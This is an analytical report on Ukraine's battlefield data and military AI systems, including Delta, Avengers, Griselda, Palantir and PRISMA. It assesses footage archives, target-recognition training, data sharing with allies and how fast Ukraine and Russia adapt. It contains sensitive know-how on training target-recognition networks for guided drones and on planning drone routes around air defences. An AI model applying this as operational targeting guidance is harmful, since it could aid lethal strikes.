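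By June 2026 the same figures were appearing in coverage of a different archive. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that a portal opened in March gave allies direct access to more than two million hours of footage, "the equivalent of 228 years", with over five terabytes arriving every day. Reuters had published all three figures for OCHI 18 months earlier. At its old pace, OCHI would have reached about 3 million hours by June 2026. The Defence Ministry, which runs the portal, counts annotated frames instead of hours and does not give partners direct access to them. Kiro's "millions of hours" may well come from the same Reuters interview.

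The Defence Ministry also collects drone video through Delta. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that prepares data for the US military, has added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian combat footage to its library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and other NATO-allied countries can train models on it. This library weakens the ministry's claim that private companies could hardly build a dataset as large and good as its own.

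Before Kiro called the data "unique", the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in March 2026 that nobody else in the world had such an array of battlefield data, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. In October, however, the Russian Defence Ministry announced that it had given developers access to a database of video from FPV, multicopter and fixed-wing drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that more than 40 organisations were connected to it. The ministry had also written a standard classifier so that all developers sort objects into the same categories. It apparently gave no figure for the size of the database, so outsiders can't tell which country's archive is larger.

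Whether Ukraine's data is unique therefore depends on who wants it. Western developers need pictures of Russian equipment under real conditions, and Russia's archive would presumably show mostly Ukrainian equipment even if those developers could obtain it. An analysis in Lawfare argues that synthetic data cannot reliably replace combat footage, and that Western forces record little of the data they could use. Ukraine can offer these developers something rare, but this does not mean it has an advantage over Russia, which needs pictures of Ukrainian equipment and has plenty of them.

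### Turning video into training data

An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. If a reconnaissance drone spends that hour above a tree line, most of the frames show trees. Someone, often using software, has to select the useful ones, such as those showing a vehicle from several angles and the same vehicle half hidden. The selection also has to include some tractors, wrecks and empty fields, so that the network learns what to ignore.

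An annotator then draws a box around each object and labels it from a fixed list. Another person should check the labels, because a network learns mistakes as readily as correct answers. If annotators often label self-propelled guns as tanks, the network will do the same and may report high confidence. *The Combat Data Market*, published by the newsletter ghostfleet, makes this point about poorly labelled combat data and argues that having the biggest archive will not be enough to win.

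During training, the network predicts what is in each frame and where. A program measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's answer, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole dataset. Developers then test the network on footage left out of training. They should leave out whole flights, because a frame taken a thirtieth of a second after a training frame is almost the same picture, and the network could pass by memorizing the training frames.

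The scale of the job explains why so little footage gets this far. The table converts the collections into frames at 30 a second.

| Collection | Hours of video | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs (annotated frames) | 46, if continuous | 5 million |
| Enabled Intelligence | 500,000 | 54 billion |
| One million hours | 1,000,000 | 108 billion |
| OCHI, December 2024 | 2,000,000 | 216 billion |

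Avengers Labs, the Defence Ministry's main training platform, has 5 million frames, which would make less than two days of continuous video. Spread evenly over an archive the size of OCHI's, they would amount to one frame every 24 minutes. If an annotator needed 30 seconds per frame, labelling them would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. At the same rate, labelling all of OCHI's frames would take 900,000 people a year. Enabled Intelligence describes its half a million hours of video as already labelled, but they contain about 54 billion frames, too many for people to have marked one by one. Software probably did most of the labelling, or the labels describe whole clips.

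Saying that Avengers Labs holds only 46 hours' worth of information would be just as misleading, because the value of its frames depends on how much they differ. Suppose a drone hovers over one tank for ten minutes and records 18,000 frames. In survey statistics, *m* items with a correlation of *r* between them carry about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent items. With a correlation of 0.9, the 18,000 frames carry about as much information as 1.1 independent frames. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only 10. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only an analogy for training a network, but the 18,000th picture of that tank certainly adds very little. The same number of frames showing different tanks, in snow and dust, at dawn and through infrared cameras, would be far more useful.

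The number of separate flights may therefore be a better guide to value than hours or frames. Fedorov said in March that the ministry's annotated frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils AI Platform for Training Unmanned Systems*. If 50,000 flights produced 5 million frames, each flight contributed 100 frames on average. This suggests a varied dataset, as long as the flights covered different places, seasons and targets.

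Continuous video can show what a single frame cannot, such as how a driver swerves or a soldier jumps aside when a drone approaches. Dmitriev suggested that a model could learn the trajectories and angles at which weapons worked best. Developers can also pretrain a network on unlabelled video before training it on annotated frames. OCHI's archive may therefore be worth much more than the small part that anyone annotates, but for now its millions of hours are mostly raw material.

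At least one result has been published for annotated frames. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* states that a system trained on the Avengers Labs dataset detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not explain how it measured the detection rate. The 70 per cent is presumably a share of the targets that people found, since nobody knows how many were really there. The ministry also does not give the number of false alarms, which matters because a system that marked every object as a target would detect all the real ones. It does not compare the system with one trained without the combat footage.

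### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has two state platforms where companies can train models on combat data. They are easy to confuse. For example, UNITED24 Media's article on Enabled Intelligence describes one in terms that fit the other.

Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026. Brave1 built it with Palantir, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and two ministries. The platform concentrates on aerial threats, which Brave1 chose to cover first because they were the most urgent, and Brave1 planned to add other subjects later, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). It contains ordinary and thermal images of Shaheds and other aircraft, taken with different sensors in varied weather and at different times of day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging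 Brave1 Dataroom*.

This was a sensible place to start because an interceptor's network has to recognise a fairly small number of aircraft types, often against the sky. A network that looks for vehicles has to pick them out among many kinds of ground, buildings and wrecks. An interceptor is also less likely to mistake civilians for soldiers, since few civilians are in the air.

The Insider, citing Fedorov, reports that more than 100 companies were using the Dataroom to train over 80 models by 12 May 2026. Some companies may not have trained a model yet, since there may have been more companies than models. The New York Times counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones by June, so most of the models had probably not reached regular combat use.

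Avengers Labs has a much wider range, covering tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry as well as drones. The team behind Delta developed it, and most of its 5 million frames come from Delta. In August 2026 the ministry announced that Ukrainian defence companies could use it and that the first had signed licensing agreements. Applicants must not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, do business there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. The models are used mainly for terminal guidance and for drones that enter an assigned area and find a target themselves.

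Companies train their models without seeing most of the training data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, which runs the training. They can't copy or extract the data. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry also anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting.

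These precautions make the video less useful to developers. When a network misses a vehicle, a developer would normally look at the frame to find out why. The cause might be snow, an odd angle or a wrong label. A developer who can't open the frame has to guess from test scores or ask the ministry's staff. The delay also means that developers see the newest camouflage late, though the ministry has not made the length of the delay public.

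### What the footage leaves out

Footage becomes less useful for training as the battlefield's appearance changes. Russia has painted trucks with zebra stripes, and both armies weld improvised cages and screens to their vehicles. If a frame lost half its training value every year, an archive growing at a steady rate would never be worth more than about 1.4 years of fresh footage, however long Ukraine kept filming. If filming stopped, the archive would lose seven-eighths of its value in three years. The true rate surely varies by object. A T-72 tank's outline will look much the same in ten years, but a paint scheme may last only a month or two.

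A more serious gap is that annotators cannot mark vehicles or guns they do not notice. If they miss a gun under a good camouflage net, the frame enters the dataset as an empty tree line, and the network learns to treat that pattern as background. The usual test will not expose the problem, because the people who annotated the test footage would have missed the gun too. Annotators can correct some of these errors if a thermal camera filmed the same place or a later strike uncovered the gun.

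Strike videos also over-represent success. Units earn points for filmed hits, so they have little reason to submit an hour of fruitless searching. When jamming cuts an FPV drone's video link, the pilot's recording ends, often just as the flight becomes difficult. A network trained mainly on such videos would learn mostly from targets that pilots found and reached. Reconnaissance video should be less biased in this way, because crews stream it whether or not anyone hits anything.

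Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Reuters that models learn to recognise targets by shapes and colours, so they need good images as well as many of them. Poor footage from analogue cameras could still be an advantage when training a model for a cheap drone with the same camera, since training images should resemble those the model will process in use. The match is imperfect, though, because footage recorded at the pilot's end includes interference from the radio link, while the drone's computer gets its picture straight from the camera.

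The footage may be less useful to foreign buyers who have to fight somewhere else. ghostfleet doubts that it will carry over well to the sea, jungle, Pacific islands or Chinese electronic warfare. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told Reuters that machines have to learn what is or isn't a road, a natural obstacle or an ambush. A network trained on Ukrainian fields and tree lines would need some retraining for Taiwan. But wheels, gun barrels and hot engines look similar everywhere, and developers can usually adapt a trained network with far fewer new pictures than they needed to train it originally. Estonia and Finland face the same Russian equipment in a similar climate, so the footage should need much less adaptation there.

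### Does sharing give the advantage away?

Foreign partners were interested in the data before there was any formal scheme for sharing it. Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led the development of the Avengers recognition system, told dev.ua in 2025 that partners were willing to pay just to train models on the platform's data. On 12 March 2026 Fedorov announced that Ukraine would open its battlefield data to allies for training drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). The government adopted rules for the platform the same month.

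Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs under an AI agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, Livingstone writes, but had never let another country use the platform itself. In September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it, especially for systems that keep working without communications or satellite navigation. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on AI and data (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). The agreement on access to Avengers Labs is between Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Denmark's new military AI centre (Teige, 2026, *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*).

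The case for sharing is that Ukraine has more data than it can turn into weapons alone, while its allies have engineers, computing power and money. Ukraine also keeps control, because partners have to return to the platform for new frames and the ministry can refuse them. Resilience Media describes this as a change from being a passive subject of research to owning the platform. If old frames lose value quickly, Ukraine would gain little by withholding them, and it makes sense to trade them while partners still want them.

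A trained network retains much of the useful information in the frames, and a company would have little reason to use the platform if it could not keep the network it trained. Each partner therefore gains part of Ukraine's advantage and can use it in products that compete with Ukrainian ones. The restrictions on copying protect the archive and the soldiers shown in it much better than they protect Ukraine's commercial lead.

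So a great deal depends on what Ukraine gets in return. Lawfare also argues that valuable data does not guarantee leverage unless the deal is well designed. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* offers Ukraine the support of British universities, researchers and technology companies. It does not promise that British companies will supply Ukraine with the models they train or the resulting weapons. The first technology due for use is a system that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to protect a British defence site from protesters and spies. It uses Ukrainian data, though presumably not drone video, and its benefit to Ukrainian troops is not obvious. Another pilot project, on low-power AI chips for drones and robots, could help them more, but the two countries are still exploring it.

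Ukraine may benefit sooner from sharing data with companies whose weapons it already uses. According to The Insider, Fedorov presented access to battlefield data as an exchange in which corporate partners improve their systems faster and Ukraine receives new technology. The Insider gives Eric Schmidt's company as an example. If that company improved the recognition software in its Hornet drones, the improvement could reach the front directly. When a British company trains a model for the British army, Ukraine has no such direct access to the improvements unless the contract requires it.

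The risk that Russia will benefit is probably smaller than it sounds. If data leaked from the platform, it could show Russian engineers which vehicles Ukrainian networks recognise well and help them design better camouflage. But every guided drone carries a copy of its network across the front, and some crash without exploding. Russia can study those whether or not Ukraine lets British and Danish engineers use Avengers Labs.

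## What do Ukraine's battlefield data systems do?

Ukraine's battlefield data systems collect sightings of Russian troops and equipment, put them on a shared map and help units decide who will attack what. The most important is Delta, which began as a volunteer project and now belongs to the Defence Ministry. Avengers searches Delta's video for vehicles, and Griselda extracts targets from other kinds of intelligence. Ukraine also uses software from the American company Palantir to plan strikes deep inside Russia. The evidence that these systems speed up the exchange of information is fairly good. The evidence that they are accurate is weaker, because the published figures come almost entirely from people who build, run or sell the software.

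### From a sighting to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot, spent six months with the American military group that assists Ukraine. His August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, *Borrow What Works*, follows one sighting through the system. An operator is watching 30 live drone feeds in Vezha ("tower"), the part of Delta that collects video. An alert appears beside one feed because Avengers has found a probable vehicle in another crew's video. A person looks at the picture and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as a howitzer or just as a car. The operator then publishes it on Delta's map with its coordinates, the time, the image and the name of the user who reported it.

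Everyone with access to that part of the map can now work on the same object. The reconnaissance crew keeps watching it while an analyst refines the identification and a strike crew checks whether it has a drone in range. If the local commander already has authority to attack, nobody has to wait for a higher headquarters to approve the strike. According to Andreasen, a similar sighting in the US Army usually goes up through an intelligence section to a headquarters and back down to a weapon, and soldiers often retype the coordinates from one program into another.

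The Insider describes four main modules. Delta Monitor is the map and Vezha handles video. Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, and Mission Control records what each drone crew is flying, from where, along what route and for what task. A commander can therefore see the target and the crews that might attack it.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report, describes a similar sequence at an underground command post on the eastern front. A red frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on the map, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

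Much of this needs no AI. Software may recognise the vehicle or the soldier, but a shared map is essentially a database that many people can edit at once. It is useful largely because it keeps a history. An officer showed the reporters a Russian howitzer on the map, with the date it was first seen, the number of times it had been attacked and the units that had attacked it. The next crew can check this record to avoid wasting a drone on a gun that is already disabled.

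A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told reporters that it used to take at least 20 minutes to fire the first artillery rounds after a report of an enemy position, and now takes three to five. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 2 kilometres in four, so the faster response can determine whether it is still in range. This is one officer's estimate, and other changes in his unit may have contributed to the improvement. His figures are for artillery, although NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies them to drones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so it can strike within five minutes only if it is already close or in the air.

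### Avengers

Maksym Korzhenevsky led the team that developed Avengers at the Defence Ministry's innovation centre. He told dev.ua that the Ministry of Digital Transformation was the first to believe in the idea, in spring 2022, and helped persuade the military. It was hard to win support for the project because he could not promise specific results for a given budget. He had assumed that Project Maven, the Pentagon's $100 million programme for the same task, would be far ahead. After meeting people from Maven and seeing their work, he concluded his team was very good.

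Korzhenevsky also said that some of the models made with Avengers were "perhaps the best in the world". He may be right, but he offered no comparative test and is not a neutral judge. His name is on the patent for the technology, which the ministry owns, and his company now builds AI systems for Ukrainian government agencies. He said military customers sometimes insist on AI for tasks that do not need it.

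The software mainly searches video from drones and fixed cameras for vehicles and other military equipment. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, credits Avengers with the ministry's 70 per cent detection rate and says it needs as little as 2.2 seconds and can find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or poor light. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* credits both figures to Avengers Labs instead. Andreasen also repeats them, citing the ministry, so these sources are all passing on one official claim.

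Avengers probably does recognise equipment within seconds, as Kiro claims, but 2.2 seconds is only about 1 per cent of a strike that takes three to five minutes. The main benefit is that software can scan far more video than people, who get tired. An operator who displays 30 feeds still can't watch them all properly, and the vehicle in Andreasen's example was in somebody else's feed.

A detection rate of 70 per cent means that the software misses three in ten vehicles. Repeated drone passes are not independent chances to find them, because a gun under a good net is likely to escape every time, while the software detects an exposed truck again and again. If the passes were independent, two would find 91 per cent of vehicles and three would find 97 per cent. The missed 30 per cent may also include the most valuable equipment, because armies take the most trouble to hide it.

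The other well-known figure dates from September 2024, when the ministry announced that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024). That would be 624,000 a year, far too many to be different vehicles. This figure, too, presumably counts the same truck each time it appears, so it measures how many detections the software makes and gives little idea of how much equipment it has found.

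False alarms become a bigger problem as the software processes more video. If each of the roughly 100,000 streams the ministry's system processes every month produced one false alarm, operators would have to dismiss about 3,300 a day, nearly twice the 1,700 daily detections announced in 2024. The true rate could be much lower, but without knowing it, outsiders can't tell whether Avengers saves operators work or gives them different work.

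### Griselda

The Kyiv activist Dmytro Shamrai created Griselda with like-minded people. While Avengers searches images, Griselda sorts through intercepts and many other kinds of information. Its sources include social networks, news media and hacked Russian databases, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence*.

Griselda's method for processing intercepts is not public, but the task involves several steps. Software or a person has to turn speech into text, pick out the places, units and weapons mentioned, and convert place names into coordinates. The system then has to work out whether three messages describe three guns or one. Each step can go wrong. For example, soldiers use code words, and several villages may share a name. A mistake could mark a target where there is nothing, or where there are civilians.

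Griselda's results go to Delta and to four other programs that Ukrainian soldiers use: Kropyva, GisArta, Ukrop and Armor. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* counts Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units, among the three most-used combat systems in Ukraine.

The main person vouching for Griselda is Mykhailo Fedorov, who described it on social media. According to Militarnyi's report of his announcement, information reaches a recipient 28 seconds after it appears in the system. That figure excludes any earlier delay, so if an intercepted conversation about a convoy is an hour old when it enters the system, the warning is still an hour late. Lebedeva (2024), in *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces*, reports that Griselda processed almost 250,000 pieces of information in 2022 and gave the military about 4,000 targets a week in 2023.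 There is no published count of how many of those targets were real, how many other sources had already found, or how many were attacked.

### Delta's record

Delta has a longer record and more outside witnesses. It grew out of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began using reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014. Information about targets reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire, so the group created a shared digital map. According to Aerorozvidka co-founder Yaroslav Honchar, NATO paid for the work.

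The Insider dates the start of Delta's development to 2016, but the army largely resisted the system for years and kept to paper maps and radios. In 2020 it disbanded the unit developing Delta, according to Legalov and Baryshnikov (2026), in *Дроны, «Дельта» и другие* ("Drones, Delta and others"), a report for the Russian-language channel Current Time. The army took the software seriously only after the full-scale invasion, about six years after development began. Honchar then used Delta to combine drone footage, civilians' tips and other reports into a picture of the Russian advance on Kyiv. The armed forces formally adopted it in 2023, and in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level. More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces now use it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation.

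The most quoted praise for Delta comes from US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, who told the Senate in May 2026 that it was "absolutely incredible". He said it integrates "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform" into one network, and added, "Ours does not." His praise is more credible because he was not selling Delta and the comparison embarrassed his own army. But he exaggerated. Andreasen points out that some drones detect targets without any connection to Delta, and many artillery units have used Kropyva. Driscoll also offered no measurements.

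Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany will adapt Delta for its own forces and help build new features, though it will not get Ukraine's combat data. A NATO army's willingness to adopt Delta is better evidence of the system's quality than praise is, but it is not evidence of how many more targets Ukraine hits by using it.

Official totals do not answer that question either. Janes reported that in August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said Ukrainian forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. Kohanets's *AI-Powered Battle Network* reports that on 8 October he put the number of verified targets, destroyed or damaged, at more than 130,000 since Delta's launch. At 2,000 a day, reaching 130,000 takes 65 days, almost exactly the time between his two statements, so "launch" may have meant the order of August 2025. Either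 way, these are targets recorded in Delta, and nobody knows how many of them Ukraine would have hit without it.

There is also reason to be cautious about Ukrainian official statistics in general. OSW (2026) concluded that the lower interception rates Fedorov gave in May confirmed that the air force and the general staff had been inflating theirs. The figures for Delta and Avengers may still be accurate, but a ministry's statement alone is not enough to establish that.

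A shared map can spread errors as quickly as facts. President Zelenskyy has accused Russia of manipulating information from Delta so that Ukraine's partners see advances that have not happened, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances*. Russia has also tried to break into the system. Michigan Public (2023) reported that hackers used stolen Ukrainian military email accounts to send phishing messages to Delta's users. Ukraine's security service attributed a later operation to the Russian military intelligence group Sandworm and said it had intervened early enough to prevent full access. One stolen account could reveal much more on a shared map than under the old system of radios and paper.

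### How to test the software

An independent test could use an area where the testers know the position of every vehicle, including camouflaged ones, and have added decoys and wrecks. Drones would film it in good and bad weather. The testers would count the vehicles the software missed and the false alarms it raised per hour of video. They would also measure the time from when each target first became visible to a correct decision about it, and then to a strike. The slowest cases matter as much as the average because those are the targets that escape.

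A test of Delta would compare a team using it with a team that has the same drones and equally good crews but only radios and an ordinary digital map. A test of Avengers would give both teams Delta but only one team the Avengers alerts. Andreasen wants US exercises to record the time to a correct decision, how many times someone copies data by hand, the quality of a target's history and how well the system works when connections fail. He also lists problems to introduce on purpose, including outdated positions, duplicate reports, conflicting identifications, decoys and compromised accounts.

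Exercises so far have lacked such a comparison. Besides the 2025 exercise in Estonia, Andreasen describes one in Germany in which a Ukrainian force about the size of a platoon, perhaps a few dozen people, stopped an American armoured brigade of several thousand. But the Ukrainians also had specialised drone and electronic-warfare crews, years of combat experience and permission to attack without asking a headquarters. Andreasen draws an organisational lesson from the exercise. He wants the US Army to license Delta, but his evidence suggests that an army that bought the program and kept its old chain of command would gain much less.

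### Palantir and PRISMA

Palantir's role is clearest further from the front. After meeting its chief executive, Alex Karp, in May 2026, Fedorov listed what Ukraine had built with the company since June 2022. According to LB.ua (2026), the list included a system that analyses Russian air attacks in detail, and AI for processing intelligence and helping to plan strikes deep inside Russia. He also mentioned Brave1 Dataroom, the platform for training models on aerial targets.

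Some of this work involves combining sources. A satellite may show that a train has arrived at a depot, but it may not take another image for hours, and cloud may hide the depot when it does. Palantir's MetaConstellation lets users draw on many satellites to get images of a particular area quickly. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military uses it for reconnaissance and targeting.

Gotham, Palantir's best-known military platform, searches satellite images, sensor data, intelligence reports and other data for connections, and can help assign a weapon to a target. It is less certain whether Ukraine's forces use it. A promotional video on Palantir's website briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine, but this could be an illustration made from collected data. Fedorov has confirmed that Palantir's systems help plan long-range strikes, but he did not name Gotham.

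The public learned of PRISMA on 31 May 2026, when CNN showed a command post of Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR. According to Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, the program records where Russia intercepted earlier drones, which areas its radars covered and which routes the drones had flown. It uses these records to find gaps in Russian air defences and suggest new routes.

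This could help because a longer route can be safer. A drone that crosses three defended areas, with a 20 per cent chance of being lost in each, has a 51 per cent chance of getting through. On a longer route through five areas with a 5 per cent risk in each, the chance rises to 77 per cent. But the risks are hard to know, because Russia can move its launchers overnight and past flights reveal little about places where no drone has flown.

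It is less clear who made PRISMA than most headlines suggest. Khomenko attributes it to Palantir, and dev.ua's *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds* reports that the company helped to launch it. But The Insider notes that nobody in the video says the program's name, which appears only in the corner of a screen. The unit's commander, who uses the call sign Vector, spoke of "our own software", according to prm.ua's *Deep Inside Russia* (2026), although the same article calls PRISMA a Palantir product. Panasyuk, in *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones*, translates his words as "this software", so the phrase may be weak evidence of who made it. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, adapted for mass drone raids. This is plausible and would explain how the program could be both Ukrainian and American,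 but it is a guess by an outsider with no known access.

Vector said that the software lets his people work with thousands of drones, but a day later RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) reported that Palantir's AI itself controlled thousands of drones simultaneously. According to Panasyuk, Ukraine planned to launch about 200 attack drones on the night CNN was filming. Planning routes for 200 drones and adjusting them during a raid is impressive, but it does not require an AI that commands the drones.

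### Dependence on American companies

Losing Palantir would probably hurt Ukraine's long-range strikes and its analysis of air attacks more than its fighting at the front. Delta is mainly a Ukrainian product. According to The Insider, Karp credits Ukrainian engineers and soldiers with most of the country's targeting system but says Palantir supported part of the work. UNN's *Ukraine seeks to use AI and Big Data to combat "Shaheds"* reports that in May Ukraine and Palantir also discussed developing Delta further. There is no public information on how much of Delta, if any, would stop working without Palantir.

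Control over data is a separate risk. The Swiss army decided against Palantir in December 2025, according to dev.ua, after concluding in an internal report that it could not rule out American intelligence agencies accessing its data, even on servers in Switzerland. Ukraine has less freedom to refuse because it already relies on American intelligence and weapons. Palantir also provided much of its early help for free, which made it the established supplier before any Ukrainian competitor existed.

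Ukraine is trying to build such competitors. In July 2026 a military research institute presented Marichka, a system that compares the two sides' forces, estimates losses and shows commanders several possible plans. It is supposed to give a brigade commander in minutes what now takes 6 to 12 hours and about 20 documents to prepare. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (2026) reports that Marichka had run only on test data and still needed to integrate classified documents. An earlier Ukrainian command system, Dzvin, ended in disputes over cost, deadlines and ownership, and the state froze it in 2021. The Defence Ministry's AI centre has also built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers commanders' questions using Delta's data, but as of August commanders had not yet tested it for planning attacks.

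Dependence on another American company, SpaceX, may be more urgent. Delta needs live video to work as Andreasen describes, and much of that video travels over SpaceX's Starlink satellites, so Ukraine only partly controls the system. The American military analyst Rob Lee told Current Time that Ukraine's situation would be considerably worse if it could not send and receive the video so quickly.

Ukraine still has an advantage during the war, because it has these services and Russia cannot buy them from the same companies. But Kiro's argument that the advantage belongs to Ukraine's own industry and will last is weaker, because an American decision could remove part of that advantage within days. After the war, Palantir can also sell what it learned in Ukraine to any customer the US government allows.

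## Who adapts faster, Ukraine or Russia?

Ukrainian developers can probably update a drone's software within weeks of a change in Russian methods, as Kiro claims. But getting a new kind of weapon to troops along the whole front takes many months. Russia also adapts quickly, and it is often better at mass-producing what works. Ukraine's advantage in speed is therefore smaller than the column suggests, and Russia may be ahead in drones that choose their own targets.

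Censor.NET's summary gives no example or measurement to support the claim that Ukraine cut its adaptation cycle from years to several weeks. The "years" are believable, since the army took about six of them to take Delta seriously. The "weeks" are harder to verify. According to Censor.NET's *Russia will definitely switch to jet-powered Shaheds; Ukraine is adapting tactics*, Fedorov compared drone development to blitz chess and said that Ukraine adapted its tactics every day. But tactics are the easiest thing to adapt. A commander can change a flight route with a phone call, but a new route doesn't help a drone whose camera is too poor to see the target.

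### The stages of the cycle

First, crews have to notice that something has changed. A pilot who loses the video feed can't tell at once whether Russia has a new jammer or the drone has a loose antenna. If a Russian countermeasure cut a crew's hit rate from 40 to 30 per cent, the crew would need about 180 launches to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At ten launches a day that takes 18 days, but ten crews that pool their results need only two. Shared software can save a lot of time, provided crews also record their misses.

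Soldiers can then report the problem within hours. An opinion piece in the Oman Observer describes Ukrainian soldiers testing new products the day after completion and sending feedback to the developers within 24 hours. Some teams deliver their products to the front by hand. This is fast, but it covers only the reporting stage. A developer who works closely with one brigade also hears mostly about that brigade's problems.

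Software speeds up the fix more than any other stage of adaptation. If a network stops recognising trucks with a new paint scheme, developers need pictures of the new scheme and perhaps a few days of retraining. If Russian drones move to frequencies that a jammer does not cover, someone may have to design, order and assemble new transmitters. In 2025, truck-mounted Ukrainian jammers were already losing effectiveness because Russian FPV drones used a wider range of frequencies.

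Developers can test a new network on recorded video in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it in flight, because a hurried update can put the same fault into thousands of drones. The file is easy to copy, but someone has to unpack stored drones to install it. If brigades hold six weeks' worth of drones and nobody updates them, the new version takes six weeks to reach the front. Crews also have to learn what has changed. That may take less than a day for a new guidance function, but training a new pilot takes weeks or months.

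Faster coding therefore shortens only part of the cycle. If a full response takes 100 days and developers spend 30 of them writing and testing code, cutting those 30 days to three reduces the total to 73 days.

A cheap change by one side can also force a slow one on the other. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert and government adviser known as "Flash". He warns that the analogue detectors Ukrainian troops use to spot incoming drones will stop working against the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, once Russia completes the switch. Ukraine noticed the change before it was complete, but new detectors have to reach every unit that relies on the old ones.

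AI guidance creates a similar problem for the defender, because it makes short-range jammers less useful. According to dev.ua, Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, therefore wants manufacturers to build early-warning systems, including airborne radio reconnaissance equipment. New software on one side would then force the other to buy new equipment for a front about 1,200 kilometres long.

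### How long did documented changes take?

ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, April 2026) give enough dates to measure some of the larger changes. The table combines the dates they give with those for Russia's copy of the Drone Line, the growth in Ukraine's supply of interceptors, and the progress of Ukrainian AI guidance.

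| Change | Side | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of fibre-optic drones grows from about 7 to 20 km | Russia | Early spring to summer 2025 | 3–5 months |
| V2U attack drones no longer carry a modem | Russia | June–July to October–November 2025 | 3–5 months |
| An army on the front copies Ukraine's Drone Line | Russia | Early 2025 to summer 2025 | About 6 months |
| Interceptors go from early combat footage to almost 950 a day | Ukraine | April to December 2025 | 8 months |
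| Molniya goes from first reports to about 2,200 launches a month | Russia | May 2024 to September 2025 | 16 months |
| AI guidance goes from "raw" to hitting moving vehicles in a state test | Ukraine | May 2025 to September 2026 | 16 months |

None of these changes took only weeks. But they don't refute Kiro, because he was talking about algorithm updates, which are smaller than any change in the table. Small updates also leave few public traces, since neither army announces changes such as training its drones to recognise a new kind of camouflage. The dates are also rough, because they show when observers noticed a change, and the engineers may have finished their work months earlier.

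In the table's six cases, both armies took three to eight months to substantially change an existing weapon or unit, and over a year to make a promising drone or technique reliable or common. That is far too few cases to show which side adapts faster on average, especially as four of them are Russian.

The Drone Line shows how quickly Russia can revise its methods. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Center group of forces had extended the scheme from one army's 18 sectors to 60 by the end of summer 2025. In the autumn it reduced the total to 54 and cut the number of deeper "isolation" sectors from 22 to 12. Two other Russian armies experimented with their own versions. These simultaneous trials suggest that Russian forces can adapt without waiting for orders from Moscow.

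### Russia's AI drones

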